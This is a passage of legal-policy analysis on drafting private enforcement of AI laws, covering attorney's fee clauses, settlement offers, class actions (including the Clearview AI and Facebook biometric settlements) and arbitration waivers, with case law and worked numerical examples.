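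Private enforcers must report their settlements to the attorney general, who publishes yearly summaries. In 2017 businesses paid about $25.8 million in 688 private settlements, an average of about $37,000 each, and about 76 percent of the money went to attorney's fees and costs. California lacks this kind of record for CIPA demand letters.

The way penalties are split helps explain the high share. Suppose a business is willing to pay $40,000 to end a case. If the parties label the whole sum a penalty, the state receives $30,000 and the plaintiff's side $10,000. If they label $36,000 as fees and $4,000 as a penalty, the state receives $3,000 and the plaintiff's side $37,000. The business pays the same either way, so it has little reason to object. Landes and Posner predicted such private deals when the state takes part of an enforcer's reward.

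A high fee share doesn't by itself prove abuse. The main benefit of a Proposition 65 case is supposed to be a warning or a safer product, and a settlement that removes lead from a children's toy might be worth far more than its small penalty. Settlement totals don't show how many products changed, how dangerous they were, or whether the lawyers' hours were reasonable. A judge must review those points when parties settle a filed suit, but not when they settle before filing.

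An AI law that lets organizations sue over missing notices and collect only attorney's fees would create some of the same incentives. If an organization's lawyer could settle with a chatbot company for $30,000 in fees before filing suit, neither would have much reason to care whether the company restored the notice. The statute could require every settlement, including one made before a suit, to state what the company will change, how many hours the lawyer worked and who receives the money. The attorney general could then publish that information and check whether the notice is there.

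## Writing the fee clause

Section 1988, the federal civil rights fee statute, lets a court, "in its discretion," award "the prevailing party" a "reasonable attorney's fee as part of the costs." The Supreme Court has had to interpret nearly every phrase, and large sums have depended on wording that Congress could easily have changed. State courts may read the same phrases differently in a state law, so a drafter who copies them into an AI bill can't be sure what they will mean.

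### Who can collect

In *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "prevailing party" to set a different standard for each side, although the term appears to treat them alike. The commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, had sued a garment company over a complaint of racial discrimination. The company won because a new law let the commission sue only over complaints still pending, and this one was not. The company then asked for its attorney's fees under a clause much like section 1988.

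The company argued that any winner should ordinarily collect attorney's fees. The commission argued that a winning defendant should collect only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. The justices rejected both positions and held that a defendant can collect if the suit was "frivolous, unreasonable, or without foundation," even if the plaintiff honestly believed in it. A winning plaintiff has enforced a policy that Congress considered important, and the fees come from someone who broke the law, but neither reason supports paying a winning defendant. Congress also wanted to discourage groundless suits, however, and judges could already award fees for bad faith without a statute. The company collected no fees because the commission's reading of the new law had been reasonable.

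The justices warned judges not to conclude that a suit was unreasonable just because it failed, since important facts may emerge only at trial. A plaintiff can still owe fees for continuing a suit after it has clearly become groundless.

This split standard lowers what companies should pay to settle weak claims without affecting strong ones. In the earlier example, the company would pay up to $2.55 million under one-way fee-shifting to settle a class claim with a 5 percent chance of winning. If there were a 50 percent chance that a judge who ruled for the company would also find the suit frivolous and order the plaintiffs to pay the company's $2 million defense bill, the company should pay at most $1.6 million. The settlement range for the class claim with a 60 percent chance doesn't change, because no judge would call that claim frivolous. But the standard does little to deter plaintiffs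 who have no money, or demand letters that companies pay before any judge sees the claim.

Bebchuk and Chang analyze a more flexible rule, under which fees depend on how decisively a side wins as well as which side wins. In their model, a well-designed version would lead plaintiffs to sue only when they believed their cases were strong enough. *Christiansburg* is a rough form of this rule that makes plaintiffs pay the defendant's fees only after the most decisive losses. A legislature could make people who file many nearly identical claims pay after less decisive losses.

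California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 avoid the ambiguity by offering fees only to plaintiffs. That creates a smaller risk, which the justices mentioned in a footnote. A plaintiff who sued in bad faith could argue that a plaintiff-only clause displaces the courts' older power to award fees for bad faith, so the company could not recover its fees. Adding a sentence that preserves that power would prevent the argument.

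### "May" or "shall"

Federal wage and truth-in-lending laws require courts to award a fee to a winning plaintiff, while the Privacy Act of 1974 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 only permit it. The difference is small in civil rights cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Piggie Park* that judges should award the fee unless special circumstances would make it unjust.

That reading rested on the purpose of the Civil Rights Act. An Oregon judge might decide that "may award" in a chatbot law lets judges deny fees to a winning plaintiff, and lawyers would have to consider that risk before taking a case. If a lawyer expects judges to grant fees after four wins out of five, a $40,000 fee is worth only $32,000, even in a case that is certain to succeed.

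"Shall" removes that uncertainty, but it also obliges a judge to award some fee even when a company corrected a minor breach and compensated the user before the suit began. A drafter can write "shall" and list exceptions for such cases. The word "reasonable" would still let the judge control the amount.

### From hours to dollars

In *Hensley v. Eckerhart* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court made the lodestar the starting point for a reasonable fee and explained when to reduce it. Patients confined in a Missouri state hospital had challenged their treatment and living conditions, and a judge found constitutional violations in five of six areas. Their four lawyers claimed 2,985 hours at $40 to $65 an hour, about $150,000, and asked for an increase of 30 to 50 percent. The judge refused the increase, cut one lawyer's hours by 30 percent for inexperience and poor records, and awarded $133,332.25.

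The hospital officials objected to paying for work on claims the patients had lost. They said 70 to 80 percent of the lawyers' time had gone into staffing, the one area where the judge found no violation. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the judge had not properly considered how the fee related to the patients' success. It held that a judge should exclude hours spent on a losing claim that is unrelated to the winning ones. If the claims are related, a lawyer who gets an excellent result should receive the full fee despite losing some arguments, but one who gets a limited result should receive less.

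Suppose a software update deletes a chatbot's notice and its suicide-prevention protocol. A user sues over both and adds an unrelated claim that the company sold the user's email address. The user wins only on the notice.

| Step | Change | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyer, 60 hours at $500 | +$30,000 | $30,000 |
| Junior lawyer, 100 hours at $300 | +$30,000 | $60,000 |
| Paralegal, 20 hours at $100 | +$2,000 | $62,000 |
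| Remove 10 junior hours that duplicated other work | −$3,000 | $59,000 |
| Remove 30 junior hours on the email claim | −$9,000 | $50,000 |
| Reduce by 30 percent for limited success | −$15,000 | $35,000 |

The last step is the hardest to predict. One judge might leave the fee at $50,000 because the same update caused both failures, while another might cut it by more than 30 percent because the protocol was the main reason for suing. *Hensley* gives no formula, so a statute that lists several duties should specify whether success on one of them justifies a full fee.

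Even the reduced fee is 35 times the user's $1,000 in damages. In *Riverside v. Rivera* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court also allowed a fee much larger than the damages, under section 1988. Police in Riverside, California, had broken up a party without a warrant, using tear gas and unnecessary force. Eight guests won $33,350. Their lawyers had worked 1,946.75 hours at $125 an hour, and their law clerks 84.5 hours at $25, for a total fee of $245,456.25, more than seven times the damages.

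The justices upheld the fee by five votes to four and rejected a rule tying fees to damages. Four of the five reasoned that damages don't measure the public benefit of a civil rights case, and that a proportional limit would leave people with sound but small claims unable to find a lawyer. Justice Powell supplied the fifth vote, relying largely on the trial judge's detailed findings. Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that the number of hours worth spending on a case depends on how much the client can expect to recover.

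The guests had sued the city, its police chief and 30 officers, and won against the city and five officers. The trial judge did not reduce the fee to exclude the claims against the others, because nobody knew which officer had done what until the trial was over. A user harmed by an AI product may have the same trouble working out whether the developer, the operator or an outside vendor caused the failure. If judges refused to award fees for time spent finding out, lawyers would have less reason to investigate.

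Capping fees at three times the damages would undermine a law like SB 243. A $1,000 award would allow a fee of at most $3,000, which pays for seven and a half hours of work at $400 an hour. But Rehnquist's objection is persuasive when a lawyer keeps working after the company has offered everything the client could win. A rule on settlement offers can address that situation more precisely than a cap.

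### Paying for lost cases

A lodestar fee covers the hours a lawyer spends on winning cases but not on losing ones. Suppose a lawyer takes ten cases of 100 hours each, at a market rate of $400 an hour, and wins six. The work is worth $400,000, but the fee awards total $240,000, or 60 percent of that. The market rate includes profit, so the lawyer may still cover rent and salaries, but would earn more from clients who pay by the hour, win or lose.

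One answer is a multiplier, which raises the fee in successful cases to make up for the lost ones. In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), a Vermont landowner had won an order closing a city landfill, and the trial judge added 25 percent to a lodestar of $198,027.50 because the lawyers had risked earning nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court struck out the increase and barred such multipliers under the typical federal fee statute. It reasoned that fully offsetting the risk in each case would leave lawyers no reason to prefer strong claims to weak ones, since the multiplier would be 5 for a claim with a 20 percent chance of winning but only 1.25 for a claim with an 80 percent chance.

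The objection is weaker if every winning case gets the same multiplier, an option that *Compensation for Risk* (Carroll 2019) discusses. The table shows what a lawyer can expect to receive for every $100 of work.

| Chance of winning | No multiplier | Multiplier set for each case | Uniform multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 | $100 | $30 |
| 60% | $60 | $100 | $90 |
| 80% | $80 | $100 | $120 |

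A uniform multiplier preserves the preference for strong claims. The majority in *Dague* also objected that it overpays lawyers whose cases are safer than average, as the extra $20 in the last row shows. Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that without any multiplier, lawyers would favor even a weak case with guaranteed pay over a strong one that paid only if they won. For small claims and suits seeking only an injunction, his concern seems more serious than the overpayment.

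*Perdue v. Kenny A.* (2010) limited a different kind of increase, for excellent work. In a suit on behalf of Georgia foster children, a judge had raised the fee by 75 percent, from about $6 million to $10.5 million. The Supreme Court held that judges may add to the lodestar for superior performance only in rare and exceptional circumstances.

In *Ketchum v. Moses* (2001), California's supreme court declined to follow *Dague* and let judges raise a lodestar to reflect the risk of nonpayment. In a suit under SB 243, a judge could apply a multiplier of 1.5 and raise a $40,000 lodestar to $60,000. A drafter in another state who wants that result should expressly authorize a multiplier, cap it, and bar it where the damages alone would have attracted a lawyer.

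### Offers that cut off fees

Rule 68 of the federal court rules lets a defendant make a formal settlement offer before trial. A plaintiff who rejects it and then wins no more than the offer must pay the "costs" incurred after the offer was made. "Costs" usually means small items such as court fees.

*Marek v. Chesny* (1985) made the rule far more important. Police officers had shot and killed a man, and his father sued. The officers offered $100,000, including the costs and attorney's fees to date. The father refused, won $60,000 at trial, and requested $171,692.47 in costs, including attorney's fees. About $32,000 of those costs came from before the offer. Added to the verdict, they brought his total to $92,000, less than the officers had offered. Because section 1988 awards fees "as part of the costs," the U.S. Supreme Court held that the officers did not have to pay the roughly $140,000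 in costs, including attorney's fees, that came after the offer.

Suppose a chatbot user has a $1,000 claim, and the user's lawyer has already done ten hours of work on it, worth $4,000. If the company offers $5,000, the user cannot do better at trial, because the statute fixes the damages. If the user refuses, another ninety hours of work would be worth $36,000, but the company would not have to pay for it. The company can therefore end a sound claim for $5,000 instead of about $41,000, and the lawyer has no reason to prolong the case.

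The same power can hurt a user who doesn't yet know how serious the violation was, because a company can make its offer before it has to hand over the logs that would show a larger loss. Simon (1986), a law professor who had contributed to the officers' brief, advised plaintiffs' lawyers to seek more time to respond to offers. Simon also recommended fee agreements that cover cases where a client rejects a reasonable offer, or wants to accept one before the lawyer has earned much.

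An AI law can avoid the *Marek* result by awarding fees "in addition to costs," but would then lose the benefit of early offers. A better choice is to write an offer rule into the statute. The rule could end the right to later fees only if the company offers full compensation, pays the fees to date, corrects the violation, and discloses how many users the violation affected. The user should have at least 30 days to decide. Without the requirement to correct the violation, a company could pay each user who complained and leave the notice off for everyone else.

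### Trading the fee for the client's relief

A defendant can also offer the client a good settlement on the condition that the client waives the lawyer's fee. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), the legal aid lawyer Charles Johnson represented a class of more than 2,000 Idaho children with emotional and mental disabilities. One week before trial, state officials offered nearly all the changes in treatment the suit sought if the children gave up any claim to fees. Johnson's employer had told him to reject such offers. He accepted because he believed he owed it to the children, then asked the judge to approve everything except the waiver.

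The judge approved the agreement, including the waiver. An appeals court removed the waiver and kept the rest, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3. The majority held that a judge can reject a settlement but cannot impose different terms on the parties. It also found that Congress had given the right to seek fees to the winning party, not to the lawyer, and had not forbidden clients to give it up. The majority feared that a ban on waivers would discourage settlement, because defendants want to know their total bill before they agree.

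That concern is reasonable in a single case, but waivers affect which cases lawyers take next. A company sued to restore a chatbot notice could agree to restore it in return for a full waiver of fees. This costs the company little, but the user's lawyer goes unpaid. The user has no reason to refuse, and in an ordinary individual suit no judge reviews the settlement. A lawyer who expects such offers will avoid suits that seek only an injunction.

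The New York City Bar Association had tried to address this through its ethics opinions. Its *Formal Opinion 1987-4* (1987) withdrew two of them solely because of *Evans*.

A legislature can award the fee directly to the lawyer, but then the lawyer could hold up a settlement that the client wants. It can instead require the parties to agree on the client's relief before they discuss fees, although they could evade that rule by discussing fees privately. The most practical rule would probably let the parties negotiate relief and fees as a single total but require a judge to approve any fee waiver or deep discount. The judge would ask whether the company routinely demands waivers and whether the client got something valuable in return. To save court time, the statute could limit this review to cases in which the lawyer receives less than half of the lodestar.

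### Florida's five years of two-way fee-shifting

The best field evidence on two-way fee-shifting, which economists call the English rule, comes from Florida, which adopted it for medical malpractice suits in 1980 and repealed it in 1985. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that under the two-way rule plaintiffs won more often at trial, juries awarded more on average, and cases settled for more. They attributed this to people with weak claims dropping out, which left stronger claims.

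Hughes and Snyder's Florida data covered about 8,050 malpractice claims, two thirds of them under the two-way rule. A fee rule also changes which cases settle, so the trials under one rule are not comparable with those under the other. Hughes and Snyder used a statistical correction for this, but it depends on strong assumptions about how the two groups differ.

*Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) returned to the question with an archive of 59,573 claims and a different method. Suppose 8 percent of claims go to trial under the American rule and 10 percent under the two-way rule. One fifth of the two-way trials are then extra, but nobody can tell which ones. Removing the highest fifth of awards from those trials gives the lowest plausible estimate of the rule's effect, and removing the lowest fifth gives the highest. If both estimates are above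 zero, the estimated effect is positive regardless of which trials were extra.

With this method, the median award at trial and the average settlement were both higher under the two-way rule. Helland and Yoon found no clear difference in defense costs. The settlement result became less certain once they allowed for the possibility that the rule affected which claims people dropped. The published version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, reports increases in both the average and the median settlement.

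The studies differ on whether plaintiffs dropped more claims under the two-way rule. This matters because the rule is supposed to remove weak cases by getting plaintiffs to drop them. In older figures from the experiment, plaintiffs dropped 54 percent of suits under the two-way rule, compared with 44 percent before. In Helland and Yoon's data, they dropped 33 percent of claims under the two-way rule and 36 percent under the American rule. Different definitions and periods may explain some of the gap, but the two sets of figures also move in opposite directions. The evidence that awards were higher is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they were higher.

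Even if weak claims did disappear, the average payment could also have risen because people with small, sound claims didn't make them. A patient with a sound claim for $10,000 might have been deterred by fear of owing the doctor's legal bill. Losing such claims raises the average just as losing weak ones does, and the data don't include people who never made a claim.

The timing of lawsuits suggests that some plaintiffs liked the two-way rule. Among people injured in 1984 who sued the next year, filings jumped in August and September 1985, just before the October repeal. Helland and Yoon read this as an attempt to stay under the two-way rule, even though the date of injury normally decided which rule applied. The Florida Medical Association, which had pushed for the law, sought its repeal after a court ordered a doctor to pay a patient's lawyers a multimillion-dollar fee. Many losing patients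 lack the insurance or property that a losing doctor usually has to cover such an award.

A malpractice plaintiff may have hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake, so Florida's experience is weak evidence of how a $1,000 chatbot claim would fare. That experience is more relevant to AI suits over serious injuries, where two-way fee-shifting might discourage weak claims but could also expose developers to large fee awards.

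### When fees make judges cautious

A generous fee clause might weaken the right it is supposed to enforce. Lemos (2011) argues in *Special Incentives to Sue* that judges may respond to fee awards and other rewards for suing by reading the underlying rights more narrowly. A judge who sees lawyers collecting large fees for small violations can't rewrite the fee clause, but can rule that the law doesn't cover those violations. That narrower reading also limits the attorney general in later cases under the same statute.

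The effect is hard to measure, because legislatures attach fees to particular kinds of rights, and judges might have read those rights narrowly even without the fees. BIPA is a clear counterexample, since the Illinois Supreme Court read it broadly in *Rosenbach* and *Cothron* despite its fixed damages and fee clause. Lemos's argument still gives drafters a reason to define each duty precisely and keep the total cost of minor violations low, so that judges feel less pressure to limit the law themselves.

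### Sample wordings

Each clause in the first column is short enough to appeal to a drafter, and each invites a foreseeable failure.

| Wording | Failure it invites | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "The court may award the prevailing party a reasonable attorney's fee." | A judge might make a user who brought a reasonable claim pay the company's lawyers | Limit a defendant's fees to suits that were frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation |
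| "The losing party shall pay the winning party's attorney's fees." | Users with good but uncertain claims don't sue | Cap what an individual can owe |
| "A prevailing plaintiff shall recover attorney's fees." | A lawyer can run up a large fee after the company has offered full relief | End later fees once the plaintiff rejects an offer that meets the statute's conditions |
| "Attorney's fees may not exceed three times the damages." | A plaintiff who wins only an injunction gets no fee | Have the judge weigh all the relief, including changes in the company's conduct |
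| "A reasonable attorney's fee as part of the costs." | An early offer can cut off fees before the user knows the facts | Award fees "in addition to costs" and write a separate offer rule |
| "The court may increase the fee for the risk of nonpayment." | The weakest cases earn the largest increases | Set one capped multiplier for cases in which damages would not attract a lawyer |
| "No settlement may waive attorney's fees." | A company that can't fix its total bill may refuse to settle | Allow a waiver if a judge approves it |

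## Class actions, arbitration and control of settlements

A fee clause may persuade a lawyer to take a case, but in an individual suit the client still decides how to run it and when to settle. In a class action, most of the clients have never met the lawyers and may not know the case exists. A few class representatives are supposed to decide for the rest, and a judge has to approve any settlement, but in practice the lawyers have most of the control. If the users agreed to arbitration, there may be no class and no judge.

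### When claims about AI are alike enough to group

Rule 23 of the federal court rules, which many states have copied, requires a judge to certify a class before it can win anything. The members must share an important question of law or fact, and their representatives must be able to protect the interests of all members. In most suits for damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones.

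The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend explains that AI can make group litigation easier or harder. People affected by a system have similar claims when it replaces many human decision-makers, but their claims differ when it tailors its output to each person. *Private Enforcement in the Artificial Intelligence Age* (Coleman, 2026) calls his article a "convincing, but cautious" case for group litigation.

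In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotions, largely because thousands of managers had made the decisions separately. If a single program had made those decisions, the women could have tested it for bias, and the result would have been relevant to all their claims. A company that uses such a program can still argue that people made the final choice. For example, landlords accused of fixing rents through RealPage's pricing software say that it only gave them recommendations.

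Users' claims over face scans in the iPhone's photo software are similar to one another. Apple's software allegedly scanned faces in the same way on every phone, so one trial could establish whether the scanning broke Illinois law. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed the class action to advance (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). The suits by families who blame ChatGPT for a death or a breakdown differ much more from one another, because each depends on what the chatbot told one person over weeks or months and on what else was happening in that person's life. Courts can coordinate such cases, but a single trial could hardly decide them all.

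A statute that requires proof of personal harm also makes class actions harder, even if it never mentions them. In the missing-notice example, one software update removed the notice for all 20,000 California users, and that shared cause favors a class action. But SB 243 requires injury in fact, so the company would argue that the judge must determine whether the missing notice misled each user. BIPA avoids that problem by requiring no harm beyond the violation. SB 1119 requires "serious emotional distress", which makes a class action very unlikely.

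That can matter more for AI than for other products. If a plaintiff needs experts to analyze an algorithm, even a sound $100,000 claim can cost $200,000 to litigate, so it is worth bringing only if many people share the expense.

A state legislature that wants to prevent class actions can't rely on a ban. New York had barred class actions for statutory penalties, but in *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010) the Supreme Court let one go ahead in federal court under Rule 23, with a lead plaintiff whose own claim was for about $500. Lower courts disagree about whether a ban would apply in federal court if it were part of the statute that creates the right. A limit on total damages is safer because it applies in both state and federal court.

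### Moving liability to developers and loosening proof of causation

Wilf-Townsend describes two changes to liability rules that would make AI claims easier to group, one of which is to hold a model's developer liable, as well as or instead of the companies and people who use the model. In the copyright suits against AI companies, for example, whether a developer broke the law by copying books to train a model is much the same question for every author. But whether the model later produced text too close to a particular book depends on the book, the output and what the user typed.

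Holding developers liable has drawbacks. A developer may have to answer for operators' decisions that it can't see, and may respond by refusing to supply small operators. Operators would have less reason to be careful, although they can often prevent harm more cheaply than the developer can. If everyone harmed through a hundred products can sue the same developer, it may have to settle even weak claims. In the missing-notice example, the operator's update caused the whole problem, so suing the developer would achieve nothing. A statute could hold the developer liable for defects present at release and the operator for what it changed afterward.

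The other change is to stop requiring each person to prove that the violation caused them a loss. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant claimed that the pharmacy chain's AI-scored video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bars employers from requiring. On that theory, every applicant who took the interview had a claim, including those who got the job. BIPA works in much the same way. The drawback is that people who lost nothing get paid, and federal judges may find that they have no standing.

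Legislators could instead make the company pay for the total harm and divide the money. Suppose a brokerage's chatbot recommends high-fee funds to 5,000 customers, and experts show that an unbiased chatbot would have recommended them to only 4,000. The firm therefore steered about 1,000 people wrongly. Suppose each of them lost $500. Nobody can tell which customers they were, and rerunning the conversations wouldn't identify them, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

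If the law requires individual proof, the firm pays nothing. If it pays all 5,000 customers $500, it pays $2.5 million for $500,000 of harm. Under the third approach, it pays $500,000 and each customer receives $100. That gives the firm the right incentive to be careful, but the customers it steered recover only a fifth of their losses, and the other 4,000 receive money even though they lost nothing. Judges have been reluctant to adopt this approach on their own in toxic chemical cases, so a statute would have to authorize it.

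### Clearview AI's settlement

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from public websites and used them to build a search engine for faces. A customer could upload a picture of a stranger and find others of the same person, with links to where they appeared. After a newspaper exposed the company in January 2020, people across the country sued, and a federal court in Chicago took charge of eleven of the cases. The plaintiffs sought to represent everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, with separate subclasses for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia.

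Clearview couldn't afford to pay a class of that size. A retired judge who mediated the talks concluded that the company might run out of money before a trial ended, and that in a bankruptcy some of its lenders would be paid before the class. So the two sides agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview. The Northern District of Illinois approved the deal in 2025 in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. It valued the stake at $51.75 million, based on an estimate that the whole company was worth $225 million.

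Under the Clearview settlement, the class would get money if the company went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell the class's rights to an investor or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since final approval. The lawyers would take 39.1 percent of any money paid, or about $20.2 million at the settlement's estimated value. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

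Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal, arguing that it would not stop the conduct, that the class might receive nothing, and that the lawyers' share was unusually high. The trial judge answered that courts in the region often approve fees of 30 percent or more and that the case had been long and complex.

None of the eight original class representatives would agree to the settlement. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' attorneys had wanted other strategies, such as settling for an injunction alone and using the available cash for attorney's fees, or litigating until Clearview went bankrupt. The lead lawyers replaced all eight with four new representatives. The settlement failed because each of the four lived in one of the favored states.

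The agreement gave ten shares of the money to each claimant from Illinois, five to each from California, New York or Virginia, and one to everyone else. Suppose 100,000 people file claims, with 30,000 from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 40,000 from the rest of the country. About $31.5 million remains after the lawyers' fees, so an Illinois claimant gets $643, a Californian $322 and a Texan $64. Nobody in the negotiations had a reason to ask for two shares for the last group, but if a lawyer for that group had won them, each member would get $119 and the Illinois payment would fall to $595.

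The Seventh Circuit set aside the approval on 13 July 2026. Writing for the court in *In re: Clearview AI*, Judge Hamilton (2026) said that claims under BIPA were probably worth more than the others. But the judges could not tell whether ten to one was a fair ratio, because no representative or lawyer had spoken only for the people who would get the least. In any new settlement, the nationwide group needs its own representative and lawyer. The court also called the replacement of all eight representatives a potential "red flag" for the trial judge to examine.

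The court did not object to the rest of the settlement. It held that a settlement can be fair without an injunction, since the class would almost certainly have had to win at trial to get one. It also accepted paying the class with a stake of uncertain value, because the company would otherwise probably have gone bankrupt. According to Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the two class members who appealed complained that the deal effectively made victims endorse the activity they had sued over. The judges thought such an objection might matter in another case, but these plaintiffs had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. The court did not rule on the 39.1 percent fee.

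A judge reviewing a settlement compares it with what the class could have won. The nationwide class had only weak claims to an injunction, so a deal without one looked reasonable. If legislators want private suits to change what companies do, they need to give plaintiffs a clear right to an injunction, because a judge is unlikely to insist on one that the law might not have provided.

### The same company, and the same law, with different results

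The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups had sued Clearview separately in an Illinois state court, seeking an injunction under BIPA but no damages. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database. It also barred Clearview from giving access to Illinois state and local agencies, including police, for five years, and it lets Illinois residents ask Clearview to block their faces from search results. A judge signed the order in May 2022, according to the ACLU. Clearview can still sell to federal agencies and other states.

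The best-known BIPA settlement, over Facebook's face recognition, produced both money and changes to Facebook's practices. The judge rejected the first version, worth $550 million, because he thought it discounted BIPA's damages too heavily, required little of Facebook and released too many claims (*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, N.D. Cal. 2021). The parties then raised the amount to $650 million. Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off by default for users who had not consented to it, and to delete class members' stored face data unless they gave express consent.

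| | Clearview class action | ACLU v. Clearview | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for individuals | Shares of a stake valued at $51.75 million | None | At least $345 per claimant |
| Change in conduct | None | Ban on most private access | Face recognition off by default |
| Lawyers' fees | 39.1%, about $20.2 million if the valuation held | $250,000 | $97.5 million, or 15% |
| Result | Appeals court vacated approval in 2026 | In force since 2022 | Judge approved it in 2021 |

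The law firm Edelson represented the ACLU and was also one of three firms for the Facebook class. The settlements therefore probably differ more because of what each client wanted and what each defendant could pay than because of the lawyers' character. An advocacy group with donors can accept a settlement that pays nobody, but class lawyers who have worked for years without pay need one that produces money.

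Only the groups that signed the ACLU settlement with Clearview can enforce it, so a person whose face turns up in a forbidden search can complain to those groups but can't sue Clearview for breaking the agreement.

### How a percentage fee affects the lawyers' choices

A lawyer paid a share of the recovery may turn down a worthwhile case, and may settle too early for the same reason. Suppose a company offers $8 million, and another 2,000 hours of work, worth $1 million, would raise the offer to $11 million. The class would gain, but at a fee of 25 percent the lawyers would earn only $750,000 for that work, so they do better by accepting the $8 million. A fee based on the lodestar can instead reward too much work.

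Like the outside lawyers Texas hired, class lawyers on a percentage fee get no direct reward for changing a company's conduct. In Clearview's case, they even stood to earn more if the company sold more face searches, because their fee would rise with the value of its shares. The appeals court approved of paying the lawyers only when the class was paid, and this did align their financial interests with those of the class. But a class member who wanted Clearview to shut down would have been represented by lawyers who stood to gain from its growth.

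In very large cases, a normal percentage can pay lawyers far more than their work would justify. The class's lawyers in the Facebook case asked for $110 million, which was 16.9 percent of the fund and came to $3,654 for each of their 30,104 hours. The judge called that a windfall and said that the size of the fund depended more on the size of the class than on the lawyers' efforts. The reduced award still paid them about $3,200 an hour. A statute can direct judges to lower the percentage as the fund grows and to consider changes in the defendant's conduct when they set the fee.

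### Claims forms and unclaimed money

Most class members never collect anything, because they have to file a claim and most don't. The Facebook order cites a Federal Trade Commission study of consumer class actions that found a median claims rate of 9 percent, and an average of 4 percent when weighted by the number of people notified. About 22 percent of the Facebook class, or nearly 1.6 million people, filed claims. Facebook notified class members inside its own service, and the lawyers got Google to move 5.7 million notices out of spam folders. Anyone who tried to leave the claims website without filing had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to others.

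Clearview had people's faces but not their names or addresses, so the settlement administrator relied on advertising to notify them. The administrator estimated that the notices reached 70 percent of American adults but that only 65,000 to 125,000 people would file valid claims, fewer than one in a thousand of the adults reached. The trial judge treated the small number of objections, sixteen, as a sign of support. It seems at least as likely that hardly anyone noticed the ads or thought an uncertain payment worth the trouble.

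What happens to unclaimed settlement money affects everyone's incentives. Suppose a company settles the missing-notice case for $4 million. The lawyers receive $1 million, which leaves $150 for each of the 20,000 users. Only 2,000 of them file claims.

| Rule for unclaimed money | Company pays | Each claimant receives | Where the other $2.7 million goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returns to the company | $1.3 million | $150 | The company |
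| Claimants share it | $4 million | $1,500 | The same 2,000 claimants |
| It goes to a charity | $4 million | $150 | The charity |
| Every user is paid without filing a claim | $4 million | $150 | The other 18,000 users |

Under the first rule, a confusing claims form saves the company money, and the lawyers lose nothing if their fee depends on the full $4 million. They would receive 77 percent of the money actually paid out. In *Pearson v. NBTY* (2014), a settlement over joint-health pills, about 12 million buyers received about $865,000 in total, while the approved fee was $1.93 million. The Seventh Circuit rejected the deal and said judges should compare the fee with what class members actually receive.

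The second rule makes the company pay in full but can give a few people more than their claims were worth, here $1,500 for a $1,000 violation. Sending the money to a charity (a cy pres award) avoids that, but the lawyers and the company may choose a charity that one of them already supports. Paying everyone automatically is usually best, and a chatbot company can often do it because it has its subscribers' payment details. A drafter could require automatic payment where the company's records allow it, and otherwise base the lawyers' fee on the money that people collect.

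### What a judge can check

Rule 23(e) lets a judge approve a class settlement only after a hearing and only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate." The judge must consider whether the representatives and lawyers served the class well, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, and whether the settlement treats class members fairly relative to each other. The judge must also consider whether the relief is adequate, given the risks of trial, how class members will get their money, and the lawyers' fees.

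Both sides want the judge to approve the settlement, so the judge may hear little about what is wrong with it. Objectors can point out the problems, as they did in Clearview's case. A federal law also requires defendants to notify state and federal officials of proposed class settlements, which gives attorneys general a chance to comment. Careful review by a judge can be worth a great deal. After the judge in the Facebook case refused to approve the first deal, the settlement grew by $100 million, more than the lawyers' entire fee.

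Judges are less good at deciding how much a claim is worth. Objectors to the Facebook deal argued that even a 15 percent chance of winning made the case worth about $1.88 billion. The judge replied that nobody can put a percentage on a jury verdict and that the 15 percent came from thin air. The Clearview trial judge likewise relied on signs of honest bargaining instead of a calculation. But even honest bargaining can produce a poor result if one side's lawyers are running out of money.

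A state can't change Rule 23 for federal courts. But if its AI law required public reports of settlements, as Proposition 65 does, judges could at least see what similar claims had settled for.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

A company can avoid most class actions by adding an arbitration clause and a class waiver to its terms of service. The arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually with no public hearing and almost no appeal. The class waiver requires each user to bring a claim alone. A chatbot company can use both because it can ask every user to click "I agree" before the first conversation. Clearview could not use them against the people in its database, because those people had never agreed to its terms.

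The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, except on grounds that would cancel any contract, such as fraud. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax they had paid on a phone advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce most class-action waivers in consumer contracts because they considered them unfair. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal act overrides that rule.

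Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, merchants showed that an expert report to prove their antitrust claim would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. The most any one of them could recover was $38,549, but the Court still enforced the waiver. It reasoned that the law gave the merchants a right to pursue their claims but did not guarantee that doing so would be worth the expense. Someone who has to prove that an algorithm discriminated could easily need expert evidence that costs more than they could recover.

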